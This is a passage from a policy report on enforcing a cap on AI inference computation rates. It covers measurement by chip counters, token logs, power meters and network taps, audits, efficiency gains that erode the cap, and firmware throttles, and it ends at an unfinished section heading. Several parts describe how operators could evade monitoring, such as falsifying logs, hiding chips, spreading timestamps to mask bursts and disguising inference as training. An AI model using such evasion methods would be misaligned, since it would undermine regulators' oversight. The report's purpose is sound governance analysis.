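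| Chip | Utilization when reading | Utilization when writing | Peak rate of hardware that achieves 10^20 FLOP/s while writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 45% | 30% | 3.3×10^20 |
| A100 | 38% | 18% | 5.6×10^20 |
| L40S | 32% | 8% | 1.25×10^21 |

By these figures, 100,000 H100s with a combined peak of 10^20 FLOP/s achieve about 4.5×10^19 when reading and 3×10^19 when writing.

*Think Before You Grid-Search* (2026) gives a formula for the gap:

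arithmetic utilization ÷ memory utilization = operations per byte in the workload ÷ operations per byte that the chip can sustain

An H20 can perform 74 operations in the time it takes to fetch one byte. In the paper's case study, a model writing for 64 conversations at once needs only about 11 operations per byte. An H20 using 80% of its memory bandwidth therefore uses only 12% of its arithmetic capacity, and better software for the arithmetic units would not raise that percentage. *FengHuang* (2025) reports that Qwen3, a Chinese model, accesses about 100 times as much data per operation when writing as when reading. In the experiments of *RAPID-Serve* (2026), models wrote about as fast with half of a chip's computing resources as with all of them.

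Longer reasoning widens the gap between peak and achieved computation rates because, as *Understanding Inference Scaling for LLMs* (2026) found, reasoning models spend almost all their time generating output.

A chip count is still useful as an upper bound on the inference rate, because chips cannot exceed their peak rate. A regulator could count chips first and measure the actual rate only where the chips' combined peak rate exceeds the cap. An operator with fewer than about 100,000 H100s in total would need no further measurement.

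### Chip performance counters

NVIDIA's chips record the share of clock cycles in which their matrix units, the circuits that do nearly all of a model's arithmetic, are active. At NVIDIA, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, convert this reading into utilization:

utilization = share of cycles with active matrix units × (current clock speed ÷ maximum clock speed)

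Multiplying a chip's utilization by its rated maximum FLOP/s gives its actual FLOP/s. If an H100's matrix units are active in 40% of cycles and its clock runs at 90% of maximum speed, its utilization is 36% (0.4 × 0.9), so it performs about 356 trillion 16-bit operations per second.

The reading does not distinguish between number formats. On a GB300, a reading of 36% could mean 900 trillion 16-bit operations per second or 5,400 trillion 4-bit ones, so the regulator also needs to know which formats the software uses. NVIDIA's profiling tools can count operations by format, but they slow the program down, so they suit spot checks better than continuous monitoring.

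In controlled tests of matrix multiplication, the counter method came within 2 percentage points of the true utilization once corrected for padding. Chips multiply matrices in blocks of fixed size and fill any leftover space with zeros, and the counter includes this wasted work. For large matrices whose dimensions fit the blocks, padding added 2% to 3% on average and at most about 9%. For small matrices, it could add more than 50%.

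The method is less proven for inference. Pedersen and colleagues compared it with software estimates for 608 training jobs and found a correlation of 0.78. Generating tokens for a few users involves matrices that are small in one dimension, so padding probably inflates the reading more than it does in training. When utilization is only 12%, an error of 2 percentage points changes the estimated rate by a sixth.

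Software estimates of utilization can be less accurate than the counters. For one training job, the software reported 54.27% utilization when the counters showed 25.58%, because its formula did not fit the model's design. Only about 20% of the workloads in NVIDIA's review reported utilization.

An operator could cheat by altering the readings on their way to the regulator or by leaving some chips out of the report. The chip maker, which writes the firmware, could also falsify the readings at the source.

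### Token and billing logs

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon already report token counts for every request, according to Ansari. Anthropic gives separate counts for input, output, reasoning and cached tokens. Ansari rates 20 ways of governing inference on a four-point scale of readiness and puts token accounting in the top category, "currently deployable". The rating means that commercial products already count tokens, but it does not guarantee that the counts would satisfy a regulator.

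The regulator needs to know the model's design to convert tokens into operations. *CCL-Bench 1.0* (2026), a benchmark for AI computing infrastructure, estimates operations per token from the number of active parameters, the structure of the attention layers and the length of the text. If the active count is unavailable, it uses the total number of parameters. For a model with a trillion parameters that uses 100 billion for each token, this would overstate most of the computation tenfold. Companies often keep these numbers secret, so the law would have to require them to tell the regulator.

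#### From a day's log to a rate

Suppose a regulator treats a company's whole service as one system. The service runs the 100-billion-parameter model, and its log for one day lists 20 trillion new input tokens, 10 trillion output tokens and 200 trillion input tokens whose results were already in the cache. The model has to process only the 30 trillion new input and output tokens. At 2×10^11 FLOP per token, excluding attention, this takes 6×10^24 FLOP. Averaged over the 86,400 seconds in a day, that is 6.9×10^19 FLOP/s, which is under the cap. If the regulator mistakenly counted the cached tokens as new, the average would be 5.3×10^20 FLOP/s, more than five times the cap.

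Demand also varies during the day. The table assumes that the busiest hour, minute and second each carry roughly twice as many tokens as they would if demand were even.

| Measurement | Share of the day's tokens | Rate (FLOP/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Whole day | 100% | 6.9×10^19 |
| Busiest hour | 7% | 1.2×10^20 |
| Busiest minute | 0.13% | 1.3×10^20 |
| Busiest second | 0.0025% | 1.5×10^20 |
| Peak rate of the chips needed for the busiest second | – | 3.9×10^20 |

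The last row assumes the H100 utilization figures above, so the company needs about 390,000 H100s. The same service is 31% below the cap by its daily average, 17% above it in the busiest hour and almost four times over it by chip count.

A daily average would let a data center run at ten times the cap for 2.4 hours. Very short periods are hard to measure from a log that records each request only when it finishes, because the log does not show when the model did the work. Claude Opus 5's longest responses take about 40 minutes in standard mode. Measuring the rate each second would require a running count from the serving software. An hourly average seems a workable compromise, especially if a separate limit on chips restricts how far a burst can exceed the cap.

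#### Errors and false entries

Token totals omit some of the computation. A log without context lengths doesn't account for the computation used by attention, which can make up more than half of the operations when the context is long. Output counts exclude draft tokens that are rejected during speculative decoding. Billing records may also omit failed requests, safety checks and use by the company's own staff.

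The company writes the log, so the company can most easily falsify it. Customers can check their own bills, which makes paid use harder to hide. Outsiders have no such check on agents that a company runs for its own research, which is where Aguirre worries most about runaway progress.

### Power draw

Power meters can show whether a large set of chips is running. An H100 draws up to 700 watts, so 100,000 of them draw up to 70 megawatts, not counting cooling and other equipment. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* describes tamper-detecting meters that could be added to existing hardware and would report each chip's energy use. The board notes that the meters cannot show what the chips are computing.

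A regulator could estimate a data center's peak computation rate by dividing its power use by the power each chip draws, then multiplying by the chip's rated peak computation rate. The result is ambiguous if the regulator does not know the chips' load, since 35 megawatts could power 50,000 H100s at full load or 100,000 at half load.

Estimating the achieved rate is harder because moving data also takes power. In the earlier B200 example, the chip fetches parameters at full speed whether it serves one conversation or 280, but its achieved rate is 280 times as high with the full batch. Its power draw cannot vary nearly as much, since even an idle chip draws some power. A power reading is therefore a weak measure of inference, although it can reveal when an operator falsely claims that a data center is idle.

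Ansari gives power monitoring the lowest readiness rating, "speculative", but that rating applies to measuring the energy used by each request, which none of the providers offers. Measuring the power use of a whole building is much easier. An operator could still evade the meter by powering some chips with a private generator, so inspectors would have to check the wiring and compare the readings with the electric utility's records.

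### Network traffic

Network equipment records how much data enters and leaves a data center. At four or five bytes per token, a connection sending one gigabit per second can carry about 28 million tokens per second. Generating tokens at that rate would take the 100-billion-parameter model about 5.6×10^18 FLOP/s.

This conversion can be off by a large factor in either direction. Images and video take up far more bytes than text, while compression reduces the number of bytes. Hidden reasoning is not sent out of the data center, so a model that writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning and sends a 500-token answer generates about 20 times as many tokens as it sends. An operator could also send meaningless data to disguise a change in activity.

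Traffic inside the data center would reveal more than traffic on its outside connections, especially about agents working together, but there is far more of it. Cankaya estimates in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps* that monitoring devices on the outside connections would cost less than 0.01% of the data center's price, but expects that monitoring of the internal connections would have to be introduced gradually.

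### Auditing how companies use their chips

In November 2026 Larsen and Dean proposed that AI companies publish Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures (VCAD), regular reports on what their chips are doing. The disclosures would support Larsen and Dean's 15% research-compute cap. The process has four steps.

1. The company logs every workload, with its GPU-hours (the number of chips multiplied by the hours they ran), the type of chip, the time and the user. For inference, it also logs the model and the number of tokens.
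2. It converts the GPU-hours of different chips into a common unit, such as H100-equivalents. People and AI systems classify each workload by whether it makes models more capable, and the company estimates how much of its hardware sits idle.
3. It publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, along with its methods, unresolved discrepancies and an estimated error rate. It also describes a random sample of about 30 projects that it classified as unrelated to capabilities.
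4. An independent auditor verifies the disclosure.

Larsen and Dean say they are not very confident in any given detail. They argue that this basic version is not robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies strong reasons to cheat. Their biggest worries include companies doing the work on outside computers and misclassifying work on capabilities. They think that with additional measures, auditors could limit the error to about 6%, even under strong pressure to cheat.

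OpenAI has an estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents. A 6% error would amount to about 100,000 of them, enough to run one undisclosed system at the cap.

GPU-hours also do not directly show a rate. An example entry on Larsen and Dean's site lists 96,000 GPU-hours on GB200s, which use B200 chips. Spread over two weeks, that is an average of 286 chips running at once. If the company did all the work in two hours, it used 48,000 chips, more than the 44,000 B200s allowed under a cap on peak 16-bit rate. The log includes a time window for each workload, so an auditor could tell these cases apart if the windows were accurate.

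Another field in the log would help auditors determine which workloads belong to the same system. Each research job's entry would link to the jobs and agents it started, and to any agent that started it. Auditors could follow these links to add up the computation of a whole team of agents, even if the company had listed them separately.

*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026) divides the auditor's job into checking that the visible chips are doing what the company says and checking that the company has no hidden chips. For the first check, an earlier proposal by Lifland and colleagues would give auditors the same access as a privileged employee. For the second, auditors could compare the log with records of chip purchases, power use and rented capacity.

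### Telling training from inference

A cap on inference also requires a way to distinguish inference from training. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* would start its monitoring of chip use by determining whether chips are training new models or running existing ones. Inspectors would have ongoing physical access to the chips until the planned tamper-resistant on-chip mechanisms were ready.

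Internal network traffic is one clue to whether chips are training a model or running inference, because chips exchange large amounts of data during training to keep their copies of the model's parameters consistent. But in reinforcement learning, a model generates many attempts at a problem and then trains on the best ones, so one project alternates between inference and training. Larsen and Dean count the generation stage as internal inference. A rate cap that exempted this stage could leave out some of a company's largest inference workloads.

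Most of this research aims to stop companies from disguising forbidden training as inference. In *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, Lui (2026) describes methods for proving that chips run only permitted models, which could support a worldwide pause on training, but warns against relying mainly on these methods. Verifying that training stays within agreed limits is probably harder, but it would allow some training to continue.

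A company that wanted to exceed a rate cap would understate its inference by disguising it as training or reporting busy chips as idle. Methods that only confirm declared inference would not detect this, so auditors would have to account for every chip, including those outside the declared inference cluster.

### Recomputing samples of declared work

An auditor can check an inference log by running part of the work again. In *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026) propose attaching network taps to every wire that carries data into or out of a data center. The taps would compute a hash of all the data passing through. A hash is a short code that changes if anyone alters the data, so if the auditor later asked for the original data behind any hash, the company could not substitute a different version.

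The auditor would then run the declared model on the same input and compare the results. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* assigns this work to powerful machines that neither side has to trust completely. Small, simple devices would handle the security-critical tasks of hashing, comparing results and controlling what information gets out. The design still needs guards and inspectors to make sure the equipment is genuine and correctly wired.

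Recomputation takes little computing power because a random sample can reveal widespread cheating. If 1% of the records are false, checking 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one false record. If each record were a 10,000-token response from the 100-billion-parameter model, the 300 checks would take about 6×10^17 FLOP. Eight H100s could do this in about three minutes at 45% utilization, since the model can process the tokens of an existing response in parallel.

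An honest company can also fail the check, because rounding differences occasionally change a word. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips*, a forum version of the system overview, warns that an agreement would quickly collapse if inspectors treated every technical bug as a deliberate violation. It recommends testing the system to learn what causes false alarms and agreeing in advance on a procedure for investigating them. The procedure would have several stages, and the company would disclose more at each one until the inspectors could tell whether the mismatch came from a technical error or from cheating.

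Recomputation can confirm which model a company used and how many tokens it processed, but not how quickly it processed them. A company could hide a burst by spreading the recorded times over a longer period. Taps that added their own timestamps would make this harder.

Agents that work together inside the data center are a more serious problem for this method. Ten thousand agents could exchange messages for days and send only a finished proof to the outside world. Taps on the outside connections would record the proof but not the messages, so the auditor would need the company's internal logs or taps on the internal network.

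### Hardware attestation

Some chips support a trusted execution environment, a protected area of the hardware that isolates a program and signs a statement identifying it. NVIDIA's H100 and B200 have this feature, but none of the four providers in Ansari's review offers it through its standard AI service. Ansari rates the feature "near-term", meaning providers could adapt it within two or three years.

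A signed statement about which program is running can give a rate only if the certified program also counts its operations, records the time and includes both in the statement. Aguirre's plan to attach attested figures for total computation and rate to every output would require something like Ansari's "workload certificates". These would link each answer to its input, model and protected hardware. Ansari puts them in the "requires R&D" category, with a timescale of about five to ten years.

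Zero-knowledge proofs would let a company prove that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model or the input. Researchers have demonstrated them on small models, but Ansari describes the extra computation for leading models as orders of magnitude too high for commercial use.

#### Verification between governments

Ansari also assessed the 20 mechanisms against different adversaries. Seventeen were inadequate against a government that runs AI in its own data centers, mostly because they depend on a provider that reports honestly, and such a government does not need an outside provider. The other three offered partial protection: trusted execution environments, cryptographic signatures on agents' actions, and provider rate limits. However, a government might be able to steal the keys that make attestations and signatures trustworthy.

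These ratings are mostly one researcher's judgment. A second rater checked the readiness of seven mechanisms, agreed on five and was one step more pessimistic about the other two. But the UN Scientific Advisory Board also doubts that confidential computing, which relies on trusted execution environments, could withstand every attack by a government. It reports that experts disagree widely about whether hardware-based verification between governments can work. The most optimistic expect it to reach production at scale in two years, at a cost of tens of millions of dollars, while others consider it impossible.

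The review *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), December 2026) concludes that the technical tools are not ready to deploy. The reviewer, a self-described non-expert, thinks a treaty pausing training today would probably require shutting down data centers. A rate cap could begin with less verification technology, since inspectors can already count chips. A peak-rate limit checked by resident inspectors seems much more realistic between rival governments than a limit on the operations chips actually perform.

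### Confidentiality and user privacy

Measuring actual inference rates can expose users' conversations and companies' secrets. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance and considers it unresolved whether existing privacy laws would allow enough monitoring to enforce a cap effectively.

Some customers have zero-data-retention agreements, which prevent the provider from storing their requests. Larsen and Dean's log would include token counts for these customers but not transcripts. An auditor could add up the tokens but could not recompute the answers. If the law exempted this traffic from recomputation, a company could hide false records in it. If the law required storage, customers such as hospitals and law firms would lose a protection they had paid for.

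Companies would also want to protect their parameters and model designs. Confidential computing could let an auditor run agreed code on a company's private data and receive only the result, such as whether a sample matched. The UN board warns that telling another government even the location or capacity of a data center could reveal strategic information.

Enforcing a rate cap usually requires less private information than enforcing a rule on how people use AI. To calculate a service's total rate, a regulator needs token counts, context lengths, times and the model's design, but not what anyone wrote. Deciding whether two sessions belong to one system is more intrusive, because it depends on whether one used the other's results. Comparing hashes could show that both sessions opened identical files without revealing the contents. But changing a single character in a file would produce a different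 hash, so an investigator of a suspected team of agents might still have to read their messages.

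## How efficiency gains weaken a fixed cap

A rate cap limits operations per second, but developers keep finding ways to do the same work with fewer operations. If the operations needed for a task fall by a factor of g each year, a fixed cap allows g^t times as much work per second after t years as it did at the start. Current estimates of g range from about 1.5 to 7.5. If g is 2.5, the cap allows nearly 100 times as much work per second after five years.

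### Which gains reduce operations

Under a cap on achieved rate, a system can do more work only if each task takes fewer operations. Under a cap on peak rate, it can also do more if its chips spend less time idle.

| Source of gain | Operations per task | More work under a cap on achieved rate? | More work under a cap on peak rate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller models that match older, larger ones | Fewer | Yes | Yes |
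| Distillation | Fewer when the model runs | Yes | Yes |
| Fewer active parameters per token | Fewer | Yes | Yes |
| Shorter reasoning | Fewer | Yes | Yes |
| Caching | Fewer | Yes | Yes |
| Lower-precision arithmetic | About the same | Only if short formats count for less | Yes |
| Better serving software | About the same | No | Yes |
| More memory bandwidth | The same | No | Yes |
| Lower profit margins | The same | No | No |

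Activating only some of a model's parameters for each token can greatly reduce computation. *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026) gives the example of a DeepSeek model that uses only 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, an 18-fold reduction. The gain at equal quality is smaller, because a model that used all 671 billion would probably perform somewhat better.

Caching has also saved a lot of computation, but coding agents already use it for nearly all the text they reread, so most of that gain has already happened.

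More memory bandwidth lets a chip generate tokens faster without changing the computation each token requires. *Separating Intelligence from Inference* (2026) compares a 70-billion-parameter model on two chips. An Apple M4 Max, a chip for personal computers, generates 10 to 11 tokens per second, and an H100, which has about eight times the bandwidth, generates about 90. Each token takes roughly 1.4×10^11 FLOP on either chip. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (2026) argues that today's chips, with their very high FLOP/s, are poorly suited to generating tokens. If chip makers shifted toward memory, chips could generate more tokens per second under the same cap on peak FLOP/s, but not under a cap on achieved FLOP/s.

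Energy savings are a poor guide to which efficiency gains weaken a cap on computation. *Photons = Tokens* (2026) lists six causes of falling AI prices and separates the four that reduce energy per token from the two that reduce only the price. The first group includes better chips and shorter number formats, which leave the number of operations about the same. The paper puts better training methods in the second group, although they are one reason that small models can now match large ones.

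### Measured rates of improvement

The most recent hardware figures come from Epoch AI. In *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*, Li combined chip sales with the Inference Performance Index, which rates chips by how much agent work they can handle. Total capacity for agent work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing power grew 2.6-fold, so each unit of 8-bit computing power could support about 1.8 times as much agent work as a year earlier. If this trend continued for five years, a fixed cap on peak 8-bit rate would allow about 17 times as much work even if the models never changed, but a cap on achieved rate would be unaffected.

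Prices reflect improvements in models as well. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) tracks the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of math, science and games of skill. That price has fallen by 47% a quarter since 2023, or about 13-fold a year. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) gives an example from GPQA Diamond, a test of PhD-level science. In January 2025, a version of OpenAI's o3 could score 75% for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question.

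The price falls fastest, by 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a score. Two years later, it falls by 32% a quarter. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge a premium for a new level of performance, until competition and better technology bring the price down. A shrinking premium makes a task cheaper without reducing the operations it takes, so 13 is probably much too high an estimate of g.

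In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) tried to separate these causes. They multiplied the number of tokens each model used on a benchmark by the lowest price any provider charged for them. Between April 2024 and November 2025, the cost of reaching a given score fell 5- to 10-fold a year among the models that offered the best value. They then repeated the analysis with only open-weight models. Any company can host these, so competition keeps their price close to the cost of running them. After also adjusting for a 30% annual fall in hardware prices, they attributed a roughly 3-fold annual improvement to algorithms. The uncertainty is large, with a 90% confidence interval of 1.5- to 6.8-fold for GPQA Diamond.

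Even a factor of 3 may be too high for a cap on achieved rate, because the calculation still includes price declines from better serving software that keeps chips busy. It may also include some of the memory and networking gains that Li's index captures.

The rate of efficiency gains also depends on the difficulty of the task. On GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that the price of achieving scores in the highest range fell 31-fold a year, compared with 1.7-fold for the lowest range. If the number of operations needed follows the same pattern, a cap weakens fastest for the most advanced abilities, which are the ones it is meant to limit.

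*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) pools four estimates of efficiency progress, one for inference and three for training. The pooled rate is 2.5-fold a year, with a range from 1.5 to 7.5. The inference estimate, based on Gundlach and colleagues' price data, is 3.2-fold a year.

*The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) studied the whole market instead of the cheapest model at each level, and found a much slower decline. Zhu matched 21,024 posted prices to a capability scale built from benchmark scores. The price per token at constant quality fell about 40% a year (a factor of 1.7) from January 2025 to July 2026, but did not fall between January and July 2026. Zhu could not establish that the price of a completed task had fallen, but had data on this for only 14 of the 87 models on Epoch's cost frontier.

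| Source | Measure | Annual factor |
|---|---|---|
| Roodman | Lowest price of a given benchmark score | 13 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same, for the best-value models | 5 to 10 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Same, without hardware and competition | about 3 |
| Tadepalli | Pooled efficiency of training and inference | 2.5 |
| Zhu | Price per token at constant quality | 1.7 |

None of the inference estimates is based on a direct count of operations. A value between 2.5 and 3.2 seems most reasonable for now, but the true figure for an achieved-rate cap could well be lower.

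### How quickly the cap loses force

To hold the permitted amount of work constant, a government would have to lower the cap as fast as efficiency improved:

cap after t years = 10^20 FLOP/s ÷ g^t

| g | Work allowed by a fixed cap after five years | Cap that would hold work constant | That cap in H100s | Years until a fixed cap allows 100 times as much work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 8 times | 1.3×10^19 | 13,000 | 11.4 |
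| 1.7 | 14 times | 7×10^18 | 7,000 | 8.7 |
| 2.5 | 98 times | 10^18 | 1,000 | 5.0 |
| 3.2 | 340 times | 3×10^17 | 300 | 4.0 |
| 7.5 | 24,000 times | 4×10^15 | 4 | 2.3 |

If efficiency improves by a factor of 2.5 a year, the cap would have to fall to 10^18 FLOP/s in five years to offset the gains. Aguirre would now only require companies to report a system at that level. If efficiency improves by a factor of 3.2 a year, the cap would have to fall to about 3×10^17 FLOP/s over the same period.

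OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations ran at an estimated 10^18 to 10^19 FLOP/s. One system at the cap could run 10 to 100 such projects at once today, and between 3,000 and 34,000 at once five years from now if g is 3.2.

Operators would probably use the extra room that efficiency gains create under a fixed cap. Epoch AI's *is a compute crunch coming* explains that greater efficiency makes new uses of AI affordable, and estimates that demand for tokens is growing roughly 10-fold a year.

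Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3- to 18-fold a year, as models grew larger and reasoned for longer. A fixed cap could therefore still restrict the most demanding new systems after it had stopped restricting older abilities.

#### Runaway progress with fixed computation

Efficiency gains could also lead to further efficiency gains. Tadepalli models AI research with a fixed number of human researchers and fixed inference hardware, which is roughly the situation of a developer whose research system is already at the cap. In this model, progress accelerates without limit only if the share of research tasks that AI can do and the amount of work it does per unit of computation both grow fast enough.

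Tadepalli ran the model 200,000 times with values drawn from the published evidence, and both conditions held in 49% of the runs. The share was zero among the fifth of runs with the slowest efficiency progress and 85% among the fifth with the fastest. Tadepalli warns against reading the 49% as a probability. The model also leaves out the computation needed for training and experiments, and too little for either could stop the acceleration. Still, the result is a serious problem for a fixed cap because Aguirre's main purpose is to prevent this kind of runaway.

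### Cheaper hardware and more operators

Falling hardware prices weaken the cap in a second way. At the 30% annual decline that Aguirre cites, a system at the cap that costs $2.2 billion today would cost about $370 million in five years, so many more organizations could afford one. Chip supply is also growing. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* reports that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

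The two effects multiply. With a g of 3.2 and the same fall in hardware prices, a given amount of work would become about 2,000 times cheaper in five years. A project that needs the $2.2 billion system today could then run on about $1.1 million worth of chips. A government might want to stop that project, but the operator's computation rate would be hundreds of times below the original cap.

Lowering the cap would bring the small operator back under the law, but the government would still have to find that operator. A cap of 3×10^17 FLOP/s would allow about 300 H100s or 120 GB300s, and MIRI's treaty drafters are already unsure whether inspectors could find a data center with 1,000 chips. With a g of 3.2, the cap would fall to the speed of a single GB300 in about nine years. It would fall to the speed of a single newer, faster chip sooner.

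### Lowering the cap

Aguirre acknowledges these problems in Keep the Future Human. He writes that as hardware improves, the system would cover smaller and smaller clusters and perhaps individual chips. Better algorithms might require a lower limit, or make the amount of computation largely irrelevant, in which case governments would have to regulate risks or capabilities directly. He cites a finding that the computation needed for a given performance in image recognition fell 2.5-fold each year. If the same were true of the most capable AI, he concludes, a limit on computation "would not be a useful one for very long".

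He proposes adjustable caps that an international agency could lower. The agency would need a reliable value of g, and Zhu's work shows that this is hard to obtain. When Zhu left out six benchmarks that models might have seen in training, the ranking of models barely changed. But under two of Zhu's three statistical methods, the estimated price decline slowed by a factor of 1.5 to 1.7 a year. Over five years, that difference would change the cap 7- to 13-fold.

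A better method would be to measure operations directly. The agency could keep a secret set of tasks, have companies run their newest models on it, and record how many operations each completed task took. Gundlach and colleagues urge evaluators to publish the resources that models use. But if a higher g led to a lower cap, companies would have a reason to keep their most efficient models out of the test, so inspectors would need access to internal models as well as released ones.

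#### How often to revise it

With a g of 3.2, a cap that the agency revised once a year would allow 3.2 times the intended amount of work just before each revision. Quarterly revisions would reduce this to about 1.3 times. But progress is uneven. In Zhu's data, half the total price decline came in two months of 2025, when new models entered the market. So the agency might do better to review the cap after major model releases as well as on fixed dates.

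Ordinary legislation would be far too slow to keep the cap up to date. Aguirre notes that the EU AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect. After that long, a fixed cap would allow 25 times as much work if g is 2.5, and almost 60 times as much if g is 3.2. Past practice is also discouraging, since the US government repeatedly raised its export thresholds for computers as ordinary machines caught up with them.

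A law could instead reduce the cap automatically, for example by 60% a year, which matches a g of 2.5. The agency would have to justify any departure from the schedule. After five years, this cap would allow only a seventh of the original amount of work if g were really 1.7, but about 240 times the original amount if g were 7.5. An automatic schedule is still safer than waiting for countries to agree on each cut, provided the agency can correct it.

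#### Systems already running

At a g of 3.2, one year's reduction would lower the cap from 10^20 to 3.1×10^19 FLOP/s, and an operator with 100,000 H100s in one system would have to remove about 69,000 of them. The operator could use those chips in separate systems, so it would not lose the whole investment. The change would hardly affect a chatbot whose conversations count separately, but a large team of research agents would have to shrink or slow down.

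Exempting existing systems would undo much of the reduction, because an operator could install a more efficient model on the same chips. To prevent this, an exemption would have to apply to a particular version of a model and end when the operator replaced it. Giving operators a year's notice would be simpler. The cap would then always be a year behind, so systems could do about 3.2 times the intended work, but this ratio would stay constant. The agency could allow for it by starting with a lower cap.

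### How much time a weakening cap buys

Aguirre argues that controlling AI is worthwhile even if it becomes harder, because his plan would provide "both valuable time and crucial control". People could use that time to study AI and decide together whether to build AGI.

The formula gives a rough estimate of how long a fixed cap would delay a dangerous project. Suppose the project would need all of OpenAI's estimated 1.7 million H100-equivalents at today's efficiency, or about 17 times the cap. Efficiency gains would bring it within the cap after about 2.4 years if g is 3.2, or 3.1 years if g is 2.5. The cap would not delay a project that needed only 10^20 FLOP/s today.

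Each tenfold reduction in the cap adds about two years to the wait if g is 3.2, and about two and a half if g is 2.5. With the cap set at Aguirre's reporting threshold of 10^18 FLOP/s, the same project would have to wait more than six years.

The cap could change g. A company that could not use more operations would have a stronger reason to reduce the number each task needs. But efficiency gains also depend on research. Tadepalli estimates that each doubling of cumulative research effort makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. If the cap slowed AI research, g would fall and the delay would last longer.

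## Enforcing the cap through provider limits, firmware and hardware

Inspectors can catch an operator who exceeds a rate cap, but a technical control could prevent the excess. AI companies already limit how quickly each customer can use their models. Chip makers could go further by enforcing a cap through firmware (the built-in software that controls a chip) or through new circuits that work only with permission. Nobody has yet built the controls that would be hardest to evade.

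### Limits set by providers

A company that sells access to a model sets a maximum number of requests and tokens per minute for each customer. If a customer exceeds either limit, the server returns an error and a time to try again. According to Ansari, in May 2026 Anthropic allowed first-tier customers 50 requests and 30,000 input tokens a minute, and fourth-tier customers 4,000 requests and up to 10 million input tokens.

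Even the larger limit is far below Aguirre's cap of 10^20 FLOP/s. The 100-billion-parameter model needs about 3.3×10^16 FLOP/s to read 10 million tokens a minute, or one three-thousandth of the cap. A government could tighten these limits quickly, since a provider can change a quota without building anything. Ansari rates provider limits as "currently deployable" for governance, adequate against customers and operators with few resources and partial against more capable ones.

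One customer's use can be spread across several limits, so adding it up takes some care. Anthropic counts requests against the same allowance wherever it processes them, but has separate limits for batch jobs and managed agents. Amazon sets a quota for each model in each region. A customer can also open several accounts. Token quotas don't adjust for model size or context length, which both affect how much computation each token requires.

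The larger weakness is that these limits apply only to customers, not to the provider. Ansari rates them as partly effective even against a government with its own data centers, arguing that it would still need a commercial platform to reach commercial scale. That seems generous for a rate cap, because a developer's own research agents never pass through the customer interface.

Cloud companies can also limit how many chips a customer rents. Ansari's companion paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), describes this kind of control as already in wide use. A rental limit suits a cap on peak rate better than a token quota does, but it does not apply to companies that own their chips, and customers can move to a provider in another country.

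### Clock and power limits

Data center operators can already lower the clock speed and power limit of NVIDIA's AI chips through software, usually to save energy. A chip's peak rate is proportional to its clock speed, so 100,000 H100s at half speed have a combined peak of about 5×10^19 FLOP/s. A regulator could ask NVIDIA for firmware that locks these settings.

A lower clock speed would slow a crowded public service but have almost no effect on a single copy running very fast. In the earlier B200 example, a single user would still get about 160 tokens per second if the arithmetic units ran at half speed, because fetching the parameters takes nearly all the time. With 280 conversations in the batch, the arithmetic would take over 12 milliseconds, and each user's speed would fall to about 80 tokens per second.

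Power limits are less precise. A chip that reaches its limit lowers its own clock speed, and how far depends on the workload.

### NVIDIA's limit on cryptocurrency mining

NVIDIA tried a throttle of its own in February 2021, when it announced that a new gaming card, the RTX 3060, would detect Ethereum mining and cut the mining speed by about half. Games would still run at full speed. Graphics cards were scarce at the time, partly because people were buying them to mine Ethereum, a cryptocurrency that then paid users for performing repetitive calculations. NVIDIA announced a separate line of cards for miners on the same day, so its aim was to steer miners to those and leave the gaming cards for gamers.

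NVIDIA described the limit as a secure link between the card's driver, its firmware and the chip. A mistake by the company let some users get around it within about three weeks of the card going on sale. NVIDIA released a stronger version in May 2021 and extended it to more of its cards. Outside programmers had restored the cards to about 70% of their full mining speed by that autumn, and to essentially all of it by May 2022, four months before Ethereum stopped using mining.

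The throttle lasted about 15 months and became less effective over time. Cards continued to sell for well above their list prices throughout 2021, so gamers saw little obvious benefit, although prices might have been even higher without the throttle.

Ethereum miners were unusually well placed to defeat NVIDIA's throttle. They kept the cards at home, earned more money every day without the limit, and broke no law by removing it. An AI company with 100,000 chips has inspectors to satisfy, employees who might report it and a great deal to lose. But mining was also easy for NVIDIA to detect, because Ethereum used one fixed algorithm. AI workloads vary much more, and firmware that slowed inference but not training would have to tell the two apart.

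### Why a limit on each chip is not enough

Even while NVIDIA's throttle worked, a miner could make up for it by buying twice as many cards, and an AI company could do the same. If firmware held every H100 to a tenth of its peak rate, 100,000 of them would reach 10^19 FLOP/s instead of 10^20, but a million, which is fewer than OpenAI already has, would still reach 10^20.

A cap on a system's computation rate needs a mechanism that covers all of the system's chips at once, because a chip can count its own operations but cannot detect whether it is working alone or with 100,000 others. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* reaches the same conclusion about training, where a developer could split a large run into parts that each stay under a chip's limit. It suggests adding either cluster-size limits or central servers that issue licenses.

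A uniform throttle would also slow every unrelated customer of a data center, including those whose systems are nowhere near the cap.

### Metered licenses

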